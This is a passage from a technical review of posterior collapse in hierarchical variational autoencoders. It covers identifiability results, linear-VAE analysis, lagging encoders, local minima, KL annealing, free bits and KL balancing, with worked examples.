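where H(data) is the entropy of the data. At the maximum, both divergences are zero. The model then generates exactly the data distribution, and the encoder gives the exact posterior. It follows that the joint distribution of images and latents is the same whether we start from the data and encode or start from the top layer and generate. The decoder p(x|z1) is therefore the correct conditional distribution for reversing the encoder's q(z1|x), and alternating between the two leaves the data distribution unchanged.

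In the two-layer example, the exact posterior of z1 is N(0.8x, 0.2). One round of the chain gives a new x equal to 0.8 times the old one, plus noise of variance 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. This leaves a variance of 1.25 unchanged, because 0.64 × 1.25 + 0.45 = 1.25. The weight w does not appear in the calculation.

Zhao and colleagues also tried this on MNIST with a trained three-layer Markov model, which would not have met the proof's conditions exactly. The digits from the chain looked about as good as those from ordinary sampling through all three layers. They compared the digits by eye, which cannot show whether the chain produced each digit as often as it should. For instance, if z1 reproduces every 7 almost perfectly, a chain that starts from a 7 may keep drawing 7s for a very long time.

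A layer above the first can carry information even under the ideal conditions in which Zhao and colleagues informally call it redundant. At w = 0.9, the two-layer example meets every condition of the proposition, and its top layer has a KL of 0.522 nats. This agrees with their own experiments on three-layer models, where almost all the variation in the generated images came from the top layer.

The chain also needs an image to start from and an encoder at every step, whereas ordinary sampling starts from the prior and uses the upper layers to determine where to draw z1. In the earlier example with separate clusters of 1s and 7s, a model that discarded z2 would have to draw z1 from some simpler distribution. If it used a standard Gaussian, about 41% of its draws would fall more than three standard deviations from both cluster centres, where the decoder has had almost no training.

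The same proof would also make the prior of an ordinary one-layer VAE redundant, since a chain that alternates between its encoder and decoder never uses that prior. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues extend the result to general hierarchies, in which the image depends on all the layers. There the chain must draw every layer from the encoder, so it still needs the upper latents but not the learned priors. The proposition therefore shows that z1 can contain everything needed to regenerate the data, but it doesn't show that training will leave the other layers empty.

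### Collapse and identifiability

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that, in models with one layer of latents, the true posterior collapses if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable. A latent variable is non-identifiable, for a given dataset and given parameters, if p(x|z) is the same for every value of z.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which p(z|x) is proportional to p(z) p(x|z). If p(x|z) does not vary with z, the posterior is proportional to the prior and so equals it. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, p(x|z) cannot vary with z.

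The theorem involves no encoder, so approximate inference is not necessary for collapse. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that has two latent units and five observed values. They sampled from its posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs no encoder. As they increased the noise in the observations, p(x|z) became flatter and the posterior moved closer to the prior, until it collapsed at a noise standard deviation of 1.5.

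Another of their examples is a small hierarchy. The top variable z2 picks one of two clusters with equal probability, z1 is Gaussian with a mean and covariance that depend on the cluster, and a fully flexible network maps z1 to the data. Suppose the data come from two well-separated clusters. One set of maximum-likelihood parameters matches the two values of z2 to the two real clusters. Another set gives z1 the same standard Gaussian distribution for both values of z2, and the network turns that single Gaussian into two clusters of data. Both solutions have the same likelihood, as in the example with w, but z2 has collapsed in the second. Here this happens in a model flexible enough to fit clusters. If the data have only one cluster, z2 has nothing to distinguish even when the parameters match the truth.

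Wang and colleagues rule out non-identifiability by using a decoder that gives a different distribution of x for every value of z. On a subset of Fashion-MNIST, all of their model's latent units were active, compared with 10% in a standard VAE, and the test log-likelihood was −242.3 nats, compared with −258.8. However, their model takes considerably more computation to train, and their theorem does not cover cases where only the approximate posterior collapses.

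Kuzina and Tomczak extend the theorem to hierarchies in two propositions. According to the first, the posterior of a layer zk collapses if and only if x and zk are independent given the layers above:

p(x | zk, layers above) = p(x | layers above).

This is the original theorem with the layers above zk held fixed. The layers below zk have to be averaged out because zk affects the image through them.

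The second proposition compares this condition with non-identifiability, which in a hierarchy means that zk makes no difference to x once all the other layers, including those below it, are known. Kuzina and Tomczak state that collapse implies non-identifiability, but that non-identifiability does not imply collapse. In a Markov hierarchy, the image does not depend on z2 once z1 is given, so z2 is non-identifiable whatever the parameters. Yet at w = 0.9, z2 carries 0.522 nats about x, and this information reaches the image through z1. Every layer above z1 is non-identifiable in the same way, whether active or empty, so non-identifiability no longer suffices for collapse.

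The other half of the second proposition needs a qualification, because Kuzina and Tomczak prove it by tracing paths in the graph of dependencies between variables, which misses independence that arises from particular parameter values. Let z1 and z2 be independent fair coins, and let x be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing z2 alone reveals nothing about x, so the posterior of z2 has collapsed. But once z1 is known, z2 determines x, so z2 is identifiable. Such cases require a decoder that receives z2 directly, so they cannot occur in a Markov hierarchy.

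The remedy of Wang and colleagues is hard to apply to hierarchies. Preventing the collapse of zk would require p(x | zk, layers above) to change with zk. Computing that distribution means averaging over all the layers below, which is intractable in a deep network. It would be simpler to require every layer to affect the image even when all the others are known, but Kuzina and Tomczak consider this possibly too restrictive, and no Markov hierarchy could satisfy it.

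## Is collapse the best solution, or does training get stuck there?

Collapse is sometimes the best solution, but training can also get stuck there. In a linear VAE, a unit collapses when the part of the data it would encode varies less than the decoder's noise, and collapse is then the best solution. In deep networks, units can also stay collapsed when a better solution exists, because training has trouble leaving the collapsed state. Most of the evidence comes from VAEs with one stochastic layer, so applying it to unused upper layers is partly inference.

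### When collapse is the optimum

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analysed a one-layer VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear. The decoder gives the image a mean of Wz + μ and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel. Statisticians already knew this generative model as probabilistic PCA. (PCA, or principal component analysis, rotates a dataset into uncorrelated directions and ranks them by variance.)

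In the best fit, each unit encodes one of the directions with the highest variance. If that direction has variance v, the unit's column in W has squared length v − σ². A direction with a variance below σ² would need a negative squared length, so the model sets the column to zero and leaves the variation to the noise. The unit then has no effect on the image, and its posterior equals the prior. The average KL divergence of a unit in use is

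½ ln(v / σ²),

so a direction with a variance of 4 and noise of variance 1 gives 0.69 nats.

Suppose the data vary along three directions, with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and the model has two units. If the noise variance stays at 2, only the first direction is worth encoding, so one unit collapses. If training also fits the noise variance, both units end up in use, even if both start collapsed. The best noise variance for a fully collapsed model is the average of the three variances, 1.75, which is below 4, so the first unit can start encoding the first direction. Once it has captured that direction, the best noise variance is the average of the other two, 0.625, which is below 1, so the second unit can start encoding the second direction. The same argument works for other datasets, because an average is below the largest value unless all the values are equal.

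Lucas and colleagues then proved that, for the linear VAE, the ELBO adds no local maxima that the log-likelihood doesn't have. Rotating the latent space leaves the likelihood unchanged, but some rotations let an encoder with independent units match the true posterior more closely. If the match is imperfect at some solution, a small rotation raises the ELBO, so that solution cannot be a local maximum. In this model, the log-likelihood itself causes collapse, and the KL term is not an additional cause.

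Li and colleagues extended the noise threshold to nonlinear networks. They started from the fully collapsed solution, in which the decoder outputs the average image for every z. If σ² exceeds the variance of every direction in the data, any small change to the encoder and decoder functions lowers the ELBO. They call this threshold a phase transition, by analogy with freezing. The analogy fits the linear formula, in which a unit's KL falls smoothly to zero as the noise rises to σ² = v and then stays there, so its slope changes abruptly at that point.

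Their experiments agreed with the prediction. On CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 × 8 grey pixels, the KL vanished near the predicted noise variance of 23.78. On Fashion-MNIST, they set the noise variance to 1 and raised the KL weight instead, and the KL vanished near the predicted weight of 22.15. The ordinary ELBO has a weight of 1, so this threshold doesn't explain complete collapse when that network is trained normally. It is more relevant to single units, which can collapse at much lower weights. Hirn (2026), in *Posterior Collapse as Automatic Spectral Pruning*, finds that units collapse one after another as the KL weight rises, starting with those that contribute least to the reconstruction. In the linear case, this order follows the PCA ranking.

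The analysis by Li and colleagues covers only small changes and treats the data as Gaussian, so a very different solution may still be better. Suppose 99% of the data values are 0, 1% are 10, and the noise variance is 1. The data variance is then 0.99, so the criterion predicts collapse. But the decoder could output 10 when z is above 3.5 and 0 otherwise, with an encoder that outputs the prior for data values of 0 and a mean of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3 for values of 10. The ELBO of this solution is about 0.37 nats per data point higher than that of the collapsed one, but a network that starts near collapse and improves in small steps would not reach it.

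### Two layers

Dang and colleagues solved a linear Markov hierarchy with two stochastic layers and a bottom-up encoder. Their objective weights the KL term between z1 and its prior given z2 by β1, and the KL term for z2 by β2. When both weights are 1, it is the ordinary ELBO. Their Theorem 3 describes the global optimum. It assumes that the encoder adds noise of a fixed variance σ1² to every unit of z1, while its noise for z2 is learned. It also assumes that both decoder steps, from z2 to z1 and from z1 to the image, have the same fixed noise variance.

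Take both KL weights, the decoder noise variance and the prior variance of z2 as 1, and σ1² as 0.5. What happens to a direction in the data then depends only on its variance v:

| Variance of the data direction | Layers that encode it, β1 = 1 | Layers that encode it, β1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | neither | neither |
| 0.5 to 1 | z1 only | neither |
| 1 to 2 | z1 only | z1 and z2 |
| Above 2 | z1 and z2 | z1 and z2 |

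To see where the thresholds for β1 = 1 come from, let s be the variance of a unit in z1 over the whole dataset, including the encoder's noise. A larger s makes the noise relatively less important, which improves the reconstruction, but it also moves z1 further from its prior. If z2 is idle, the best compromise is

s = √(v / 2).

The noise alone contributes 0.5 to s, so the unit is worth using only if the best s is above 0.5, which requires v > 0.5. When z2 is unused, the prior of z1 has a variance of 1. Once the best s exceeds 1, which requires v > 2, this prior is too narrow, and z2 becomes useful because it can shift the prior's mean from image to image. The top layer therefore encodes only variation that exceeds the noise in the step below it, just as a unit in a one-layer VAE does, with z1 in place of the data.

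Setting β1 to 2 lowers the top layer's threshold from 2 to 1. A higher KL weight normally causes collapse, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment of Li and colleagues, but β1 multiplies the mismatch between z1 and its prior, which z2 is there to reduce. Each nat that z2 removes from the KL of z1 now counts double, while each nat of KL in z2 still counts once. For a direction with a variance of 1.5 and an unused z2, the best s falls from 0.87 to 0.61 because variation in z1 is penalized more heavily. The value of s above which z2 is worth using falls further, from 1 to 0.5, so using z2 now improves the objective in this direction.

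The higher weight also stops z1 from encoding directions with variances between 0.5 and 1, and z2 doesn't encode them either. Lowering β2 instead reduces the penalty for using z2 without losing these directions, so Dang and colleagues prefer it.

The fixed noise in z1 matters here because the encoder cannot reduce it. To transmit a high-variance direction accurately, the encoder must spread the means of z1 widely, and the model then needs z2 to account for the spread. An encoder that could choose its noise level could reduce the noise instead. With both weights at 1 and both noise levels free, a linear model with an empty top layer can produce every distribution of images that one with an active top layer can. An active z2 can then do as well as an empty one, as in the scalar example with w, but no better. Dang and colleagues leave the full solution with both variances learned to future work.

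They tested the predictions on MNIST. In a linear model with σ1² at 1, theory predicted that the top layer would collapse completely at a β2 of 6.17, and its KL did reach zero there. They then replaced the linear maps with small nonlinear networks, with 16 units in each stochastic layer, and kept the noise in z1 fixed. Raising β1 from 0.25 to 1 increased the share of active units in the top layer from 34% to 100%. Raising β2 from 1 to 3 reduced it from 100% to 40%. Changing the β weights also had the predicted effects in a larger network on CIFAR-10.

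These results confirm the direction of each effect, but the model did not improve when its top layer carried more information. Raising β1 from 1 to 3 nearly doubled the top layer's KL, from 8.77 to 16.19 nats, while the test log-likelihood fell slightly, from −225.82 to −227.49 nats. All the nonlinear tests also kept the noise in z1 fixed, which most hierarchical VAEs do not do.

Dang and colleagues conjecture that when one layer of a deeper Markov hierarchy collapses completely, all the layers above it become inactive. In their model, complete collapse means that z1 no longer depends on z2. Under that definition, the conjecture is nearly certain for a Markov hierarchy, since z3 can affect the image only through z2. The conjecture also fits the networks of Sønderby and colleagues, in which every layer above z2 was empty. It does not hold under Kuzina and Tomczak's weaker definition, since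 a z2 that exactly copied z3 would count as collapsed while z3 could still carry information about the image.

### Why a collapsed unit tends to stay collapsed

In 2016, Sønderby and colleagues observed that units that became inactive early in training stayed inactive until the end. They proposed that the KL term shuts off units before they have learned anything useful, and that the optimiser then cannot revive them. They suspected that training gets stuck at either a local minimum of the loss or a saddle point, a flat spot where the loss decreases in some directions but not others.

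A linear VAE with one unit shows how a saddle point delays recovery. Let the encoder's mean be w x and the decoder's mean u z, for a data direction of variance v. The unit has collapsed when u and w are both zero. Close to that point, the ELBO changes by approximately

(v / σ²) u w − u² / (2σ²) − v w² / 2.

The first term is the improvement in reconstruction. The second is the error added by passing the noise in z to the output, and the third is the increase in KL from moving the posterior mean. The improvement depends on the product of u and w, so changing only one network doesn't help.

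When v is 4 and σ² is 1, the best solution uses the unit. Moving both weights from 0 to 0.1 raises the ELBO by 0.015 nats, but moving only the encoder weight lowers it by 0.02, and moving only the decoder weight lowers it by 0.005. The gradient at the collapsed point is exactly zero. Training can still escape because a small random deviation in the right direction grows, but the growth starts slowly. If v is below σ², every small change lowers the ELBO, which matches the threshold from the linear theory.

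Noise in the gradients makes the optimum harder to reach. Lucas and colleagues trained linear VAEs on 1,000 MNIST images, once with exact gradients and once with the usual estimates from random draws of z. Training with the estimates was slower and ended at a worse ELBO, even though this model has no bad local maxima when the observation noise is learned.

### Encoders that lag behind

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) traced collapse to the first stage of training. The true posterior changes whenever the decoder changes, and early on the encoder fails to keep up. The decoder then receives values of z that carry little information about the image and learns to ignore them.

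The linear example shows the same effect. Suppose the decoder's weight u has reached 0.1 by chance. If the encoder's weight w is still zero, the ELBO's slope with respect to u is −0.1, so training pushes the decoder back towards collapse. If w is also 0.1, the slope is +0.3, so training makes the decoder use the unit more.

According to *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020), He and colleagues also found that with an autoregressive decoder, which predicts each word or pixel from earlier ones, the encoder collapses long before the true posterior does. This order is hard to explain if the encoder merely follows a decoder that has stopped using z.

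Their remedy is to update the encoder many times before each decoder update, using the mutual information between z and the data to decide when to stop doing so. The extra updates make training considerably slower, but they prevented collapse without changing the model or the ELBO. This is good evidence that the better solution existed and that ordinary training had missed it.

The experiments used a single latent layer. The problem could be worse in a hierarchy with bottom-up inference, because the encoder for z2 reads samples of z1 and so has to follow changes in the lower encoder as well as in the decoder. Testing this would require measuring the lag in the upper encoders directly, which these experiments did not do.

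### Local minima in deep networks

*The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) distinguishes collapse caused by bad local minima of the loss from four kinds that are part of the best solution. In one, which is harmless, the model shuts off units it doesn't need. The others arise when the decoder's noise is fixed at too high a value, when a separate network learns the noise and gives unlimited probability density to a single image, or when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without z.

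They prove that even a slightly nonlinear decoder can have a bad local minimum. Their decoder is linear except for a function that outputs zero when its input is within α of zero, and otherwise moves the input towards zero by α. For any α above zero, there are datasets for which the best solution reconstructs every training point perfectly, but full collapse is also a local minimum.

The linear example helps explain why. There, escaping collapse depends on small values of u and w improving the reconstruction together. With the new function, a small u almost never produces an input larger than α, so the output stays at zero and the reconstruction doesn't improve, while moving w still increases the KL term. Training can therefore get stuck at what was a saddle point in the linear case. This probably happens only while the decoder weights are smaller than about α, so we can't tell from this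 proof alone how often real networks get stuck this way.

To address that question, they trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no KL term. On Fashion-MNIST, they used networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers in the encoder and in the decoder. The reconstruction error on the training images fell at first and then rose as the networks became deeper. A deeper network can represent anything a shallower one can, so the rise means that training failed to find a better solution that the deeper networks could represent. They saw the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and, averaged over four datasets, in networks with residual connections, which carry a signal around a group of layers.

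Dai and colleagues connect poor reconstruction to collapse through the decoder's noise. If the network reconstructs badly, the best noise variance is high, because it equals the average squared error. They also prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, any decoder that uses z has a finite noise level above which the collapsed solution scores better. Both explanations can therefore apply, since training can get stuck at a poor reconstruction and collapse is then the best response to the resulting high noise. On face images, their deeper VAEs reconstructed worse and had more units with a posterior standard deviation close to 1, the prior's value.

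If this argument is right, lowering the KL weight early in training will not always help, because the same networks reconstruct badly even with no KL term. It is less clear whether the argument applies to upper layers, because Dai and colleagues varied the number of ordinary network layers around one set of 64 latent units, not the number of stochastic layers. Child's plots also showed that the top layers can stay in use even in a very deep hierarchy.

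The clearest sign of local optima in VAEs with one latent layer comes from Lucas and colleagues, who had defended the ELBO for linear VAEs. They trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent units on MNIST and learned the noise variance from different starting values. They counted a unit as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 nats on at least 99% of images. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Starting noise variance | Final noise variance | Collapsed units | Training ELBO (nats) |
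|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.320 | 73.8% | −1022.2 |
| 1 | 1.183 | 47.9% | −1011.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.194 | 29.3% | −1025.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.194 | 23.0% | −1030.6 |
| 0.001 | 1.208 | 27.0% | −1038.7 |

The linear theory predicts the same result from every starting point, but networks that ended with almost the same noise differed by a factor of two in their share of collapsed units. Training therefore did not always find the optimum. Lowering the starting noise from 10 to 1 reduced collapse and improved the ELBO by 11 nats. Lowering it further made the ELBO worse, even though it reduced collapse more. Some of the units in the first row collapsed because training failed, but it may have been better to leave many of the collapsed units in the second row unused.

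### Steep functions between layers

Pervez and Gavves (2021), in *Spectral Smoothing Unveils Phase Transitions in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders*, propose a cause that is specific to hierarchies. A network computes the mean of z1's prior from a random draw of z2. Call this function m(z2), and suppose the prior has variance τ². If the posterior mean of z1 is μ, the KL divergence for z1 contains the term

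[ (μ − average of m)² + variance of m ] / (2τ²),

where the average and variance are over the encoder's draws of z2. A prior that is right on average can still incur a large penalty if m changes a lot between one draw and the next.

For instance, let z2 have a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and let τ² be 0.25. If m(z2) = sin(z2), its variance is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.16 nats. If m(z2) = sin(10 z2), the output covers the same range from −1 to 1, but the variance is 0.50 and the penalty is 1 nat. The model can remove the penalty by making the encoder's draws of z2 more precise, which raises the KL of z2, or by making m constant, so that z2 has no effect.

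Pervez and Gavves observe that networks between layers often have high variance of this kind. They add a smoothing parameter that suppresses rapid variation in the functions these networks compute, and report that this helps prevent collapse of the top layers. They found another phase transition, in which the KL of the top layer drops sharply to zero at a critical value of the smoothing parameter. This is probably because heavy smoothing makes the functions nearly constant. The critical value was similar across datasets for the same model, whereas the threshold of Li and colleagues depends directly on the variances in the data.

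This explanation partly supports both sides of the dispute. The penalty is part of the ELBO, so ignoring z2 may be the best response to a steep m. But if the same network could represent a smoother m that gave a higher ELBO, ordinary training failed to find it. The benefit from smoothing suggests this happens in some models.

### Changing the noise that the decoder receives

In 2026, *λ-VAE* described how a single unit collapses and proposed a way to counteract this. The KL term pulls the unit's posterior standard deviation σ towards the prior's value of 1, with a force of 1/σ − σ, while the reconstruction term pulls it down. If the reconstruction pull fades faster than the KL force as σ approaches 1, the collapsed state is stable. The paper calls this gradient imbalance and predicts that it is strongest with autoregressive decoders. A related cause is that a noisier z transmits less of what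 the encoder computed, so the decoder loses less by ignoring the unit.

The proposed remedy changes the sampling step. The decoder receives z with a standard deviation of σ^λ, where λ is above 1, but the KL term still uses σ. If a unit has σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the decoder receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, while the KL term uses 0.5. Each unit has its own λ, which is larger for units closer to collapse. This makes the units' posterior spreads more alike, which the paper calls variance equalization. In one-layer models with 30 units, the number of collapsed units fell from 16 to 1 on MNIST and from 13 to 0 on Omniglot.

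These figures show that changing the sampling step can keep units active, but not that ordinary training had been stuck, because the new objective is no longer the ELBO. On MNIST, the strongest setting reduced the decoder's noise to a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the encoder's σ was around 0.4. The KL for the actual noise would be about 1.3 nats higher per unit, or roughly 40 nats in total. The reported negative log-likelihood improved by less than that, from 97.17 to 78.43 nats. If the evaluation used the same reduced KL term as the training, the missing KL alone could account for the improvement.

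On Omniglot, the strongest setting gave sharp reconstructions, but images sampled from the prior were clearly worse than with a milder setting because the encoder's outputs had drifted away from the prior. The paper doesn't test hierarchical models, but it suggests that a separate schedule for each level might fix them.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

The most informative test for a particular model is to reactivate the idle layer temporarily, for example with a lower KL weight or extra encoder updates, and then train on the ordinary ELBO until it stops improving. If the layer stays active and the ELBO ends higher than before, training had been stuck. If the layer collapses again and the ELBO recovers as it does, the collapsed solution is better. If the layer stays active but the ELBO ends where it was before, both solutions are equally good under the objective, as in the scalar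 example.

The comparison needs the same architecture, the ELBO on the training data, and a control network that gets the same amount of extra training without the temporary change. It also needs several random starts, because runs often differ by a few nats. Lucas and colleagues report that in deep one-layer VAEs trained for a period with a reduced KL weight, the posterior usually collapsed again once training on the ordinary ELBO resumed. For those networks, this favours the explanation that collapse is the best solution.

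To test for a lagging encoder, we can freeze the decoder and train only the encoder. If the layer's KL and the ELBO both rise, it means the decoder could still use the layer but the encoder had failed to put useful information in it. If neither rises, the layer may never have been worth using, or training may have shut it off too early. The decoder ignores the layer in both cases, so only the full comparison can separate them.

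## Do KL annealing and free bits keep the upper layers in use?

KL annealing relaxes the KL penalty for a limited time, and free bits relax it for a limited amount of information. Each has brought more layers into use, but neither guarantees that a layer stays in use once training returns to the ordinary ELBO. In a Markov hierarchy, they also help the upper layers less directly than they help z1, because the upper layers affect the ELBO only through the KL term.

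### KL annealing

KL annealing, or warm-up, multiplies the KL term by a weight β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

KL annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight β that rises from 0 to 1, at which point the objective is the ELBO. The linear schedule sets β = min(1, t / T), where t is the number of epochs (passes through the training data) so far and T is the length of the warm-up in epochs.

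Bowman and colleagues applied annealing to text VAEs in 2015, with an S-shaped schedule instead of a linear one. The KL of their sentence model rose sharply while β was low, fell as β increased, and then slowly rose again. They also used word dropout, which hides some of the previous words from the decoder. Even so, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, z carried only 2 nats per sentence, and the test loss was 101 nats, against 100 for a language model with no latent variable. When they hid all the previous words, the KL rose to 15 nats and the test loss was 125 nats, against 135 for an equally restricted language model. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), annealing normally needs word dropout or early stopping, because otherwise the KL still vanishes when β reaches 1.

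The linear VAE shows why. Weighting the KL term by β has the same effect on the best solution as multiplying the decoder's noise variance σ² by β. A unit that encodes a direction of variance v therefore has a KL of ½ ln(v / βσ²), or zero if v is below βσ². With σ² at 1, two units with different variances behave as follows:

| β | KL of a unit with v = 4 (nats) | KL of a unit with v = 0.5 (nats) |
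|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 |

Both units are in use early on, but the second collapses again halfway through the warm-up because using it doesn't improve the objective at full KL weight. Using the first unit improves the objective at every β, and annealing may help by keeping that unit away from the collapsed state while the networks are still untrained. Annealing can therefore determine which of several good solutions training reaches, but it doesn't change which solution is best at the end.

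### Annealing in a stack

Sønderby and colleagues used the linear schedule in their stacked models, raising β from 0 to 1 over the first 200 of 2,000 epochs on MNIST. Training gradually pruned some of the many units that were active early, but more remained active at the end than without warm-up, and the bottom-up model used one more layer. Those units had stayed active through 1,800 epochs with β at 1, so they probably belonged to a stable solution that training without warm-up had not found.

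It is less obvious why warm-up should help an upper layer at all. In a Markov hierarchy with bottom-up inference, the reconstruction term contains only z1. While β is 0, the networks above z1 get no training signal. Once β is positive, it multiplies every term that involves them. With two layers, the part of the objective that contains z2 is

β E[log p(z1|z2) + log p(z2) − log q(z2|z1)].

The expression in brackets is the ELBO of a second VAE whose data are samples of z1. Its first term is a reconstruction term and the other two form its KL term, so β scales both equally. Warm-up therefore reduces the KL penalty relative to the reconstruction term for z1 but not for z2.

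Warm-up can help z2 only by changing z1. While β is low, the encoder can place the 1s and the 7s in tight, separate clusters, which gives z2 something to model. If z2 has learned to model the clusters by the time β reaches 1, the KL term puts less pressure on the encoder to merge them. A ladder encoder instead samples z2 first and uses it to compute z1, so the reconstruction term does train its upper layers during warm-up.

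In the bottom-up case, reducing the penalty for using z2 requires giving its KL term a lower weight than that of z1. Dang and colleagues recommend this change to β2, but they keep the weight fixed instead of raising it to 1.

### Repeating the warm-up, and how fast to do it

Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, repeat the warm-up several times. They divide training into M equal cycles. In each, β rises from 0 to 1 during the first fraction R of the cycle and stays at 1 for the rest:

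β = min(1, τ / R),

where τ is the fraction of the current cycle completed. Their defaults are M = 4 and R = 0.5, so in a run of 40,000 steps, β rises for 5,000 steps, stays at 1 for 5,000, and then drops back to 0. Like He and colleagues, Fu and colleagues blame collapse on the poor quality of z early in training. Each new cycle gives the decoder another chance to learn from z, starting with the better encoder from the cycle before.

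On the Penn Treebank, the cyclical schedule raised the KL from 0.907 to 1.955 nats, but the ELBO rose only from −102.63 to −102.46. Fu and colleagues also cycled the learning rate, which may explain even that small gain. When they kept the learning rate constant, cycling β raised the KL from 0.858 to 1.457 nats and the ELBO only from −102.78 to −102.76. The model thus put more information into z without becoming a noticeably better model of the text. They also stopped a single warm-up at β = 0.5, which raised the KL to 9.605 nats but lowered the ELBO to −106.96. All these models had one latent vector. In a bottom-up Markov stack, each return to β = 0 would also temporarily stop the upper layers from training.

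Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, studied how the speed of annealing affects training in a linear VAE with one stochastic layer. They assume that the data have very many dimensions and that training uses each example only once, so they can describe training with deterministic differential equations. For the schedule β = tanh(γt), they prove that training ends in the same state as it does with β fixed at 1. A well-chosen γ gets there sooner, but one that is too small delays convergence. With signal strength, noise strength and learning rate all set to 1, the delay occurs when γ is below (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.19. At that rate β takes about ten units of time to reach 0.96, where one unit is as many training examples as the data have dimensions. Deep networks can end in different states from different starting points, so the finding that annealing changes only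 the speed of training does not carry over to them directly.

### Free bits

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, wanted a method that needs no schedule. They divide the latent variables into K groups and maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − Σ max(λ, KLj),

where the sum runs over the groups, KLj is the KL divergence of group j averaged over a small batch of training images, and λ is the allowance.

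If three groups have KLs of 0.1, 0.9 and 3.0 nats and λ is 0.5 nats, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.9 + 3.0 = 4.4 nats, compared with 4.0 in the ordinary ELBO. The penalty stays the same whether the first group's KL falls to zero or rises to 0.5 nats, so it does not push that group towards collapse. Above 0.5 nats, each additional nat of KL adds a full nat to the penalty. If each nat of KL in a group improves the reconstruction term by only 0.3 nats, the group's KL will rise to 0.5 nats and stop there. A KL right at λ is therefore a sign that the group's information improves the reconstruction, but by less than it would add to the KL term in the ELBO.

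The choice of groups determines what the allowance protects. If a layer of ten units forms one group with an allowance of 5 nats, a single unit can use all 5 and leave the other nine unused. Ten groups with 0.5 nats each protect every unit separately, even if fewer would be enough to model the data. Kingma and colleagues group latents that share parameters, such as all positions of one feature map (a grid of latents computed with the same weights). If the KL is averaged over the batch before the allowance is applied, a group that uses 10 nats on one image in twenty and none on the others averages 0.5 nats, so it incurs no extra penalty when λ is 0.5.

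On CIFAR-10, Kingma and colleagues tried allowances λ from 0.125 to 8 and found that values from 0.125 to 2 improved the score per pixel by more than 0.1. They also plotted the nats in each layer of a 24-layer network during training, and found that the network used its stochastic layers more fully with a positive allowance than with none. They expected each group's KL to reach at least λ in practice, because more latent information generally improves the reconstruction.

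That reasoning applies less well to the upper layers of a Markov hierarchy, which can help only by lowering the KL of the layers below. In the two-layer Gaussian example, exact inference gives a total KL of 0.805 nats however the two layers divide it. With an allowance of 0.5 nats per layer, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.805 = 1.305 nats if the top layer is empty. If z2 carries 0.4 nats and z1 carries 0.405, both are within their allowances and the penalty is 1.0 nats. Free bits therefore favour an active top layer, although the two solutions score equally under the original objective. Both fit the data equally well, so the 0.4 nats in z2 improve only the modified objective.

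The example also suggests that free bits have a limit, because once z1's KL is within its allowance, lowering it further doesn't reduce the loss, and training doesn't push z2 to carry more information. The same applies to each layer and the one above it in a deeper stack. This may explain why the 15-layer ladder VAE of Maaløe and colleagues, which had no skip connections, used only its lowest seven layers, even though they used an allowance of 2 in all their main experiments.

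### What happened when BIVA lost its allowance

Maaløe and colleagues used free bits to prevent collapse in the first epochs, so they could remove them later. They trained a six-layer version of their own model, BIVA, on MNIST, then set the free-bits allowance λ to 0 and continued training until the ELBO stopped improving. The negative ELBO fell from 81.20 to 80.47 nats.

Most of that improvement came from a tighter bound rather than a better model. Maaløe and colleagues also estimated the negative log-likelihood more closely by combining 1,000 draws from the encoder for each image, and this estimate fell only from 78.67 to 78.59 nats. The gap between the bound and the closer estimate therefore shrank from 2.53 to 1.88 nats. Under the allowance, the encoder had probably been storing information that added more to the KL term than it saved in reconstruction error, and removing the allowance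 let the encoder match the true posterior more closely. On a version of MNIST with randomly redrawn pixels, the bound similarly fell from 80.60 to 80.06 nats and the closer estimate from 78.49 to 78.41.

We can't tell from these scores whether the upper layers stayed active. Maaløe and colleagues don't report the KL per layer after this extra training, and their plots of active layers come from CIFAR-10. The bound could have improved because a top layer lost a nat or two that it held only while free bits exempted them from the KL penalty. The top layer could also have kept all its information while lower layers lost some of theirs. In the two-layer example, z2 would keep its information if inference is exact, but would slowly lose it all if the encoder treats the layers as independent.

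### KL balancing

Vahdat and Kautz (2020), in *NVAE*, a very deep hierarchical VAE for images, combine warm-up with a different weight for each group of latents. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) gives the KL term as

Σ γl KLl,

where KLl is the KL of group l, given the groups above it, and the coefficient γl is proportional to the group's current KL. Groups with little information get a low penalty, which helps to revive them, and groups with a lot get a high one. The aim is for all groups to encode similar amounts.

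If three groups have KLs of 0.1, 0.9 and 3.0 nats, coefficients proportional to the KLs and averaging 1 would be 0.075, 0.675 and 2.25. The penalty on an extra nat is then thirty times as large in the third group as in the first, so the model can lower its loss by moving information from the third group to the first. Ordinary warm-up doesn't have this effect because it weights every layer equally. In the two-layer example, balancing would push the layers towards an even split of about 0.40 nats each.

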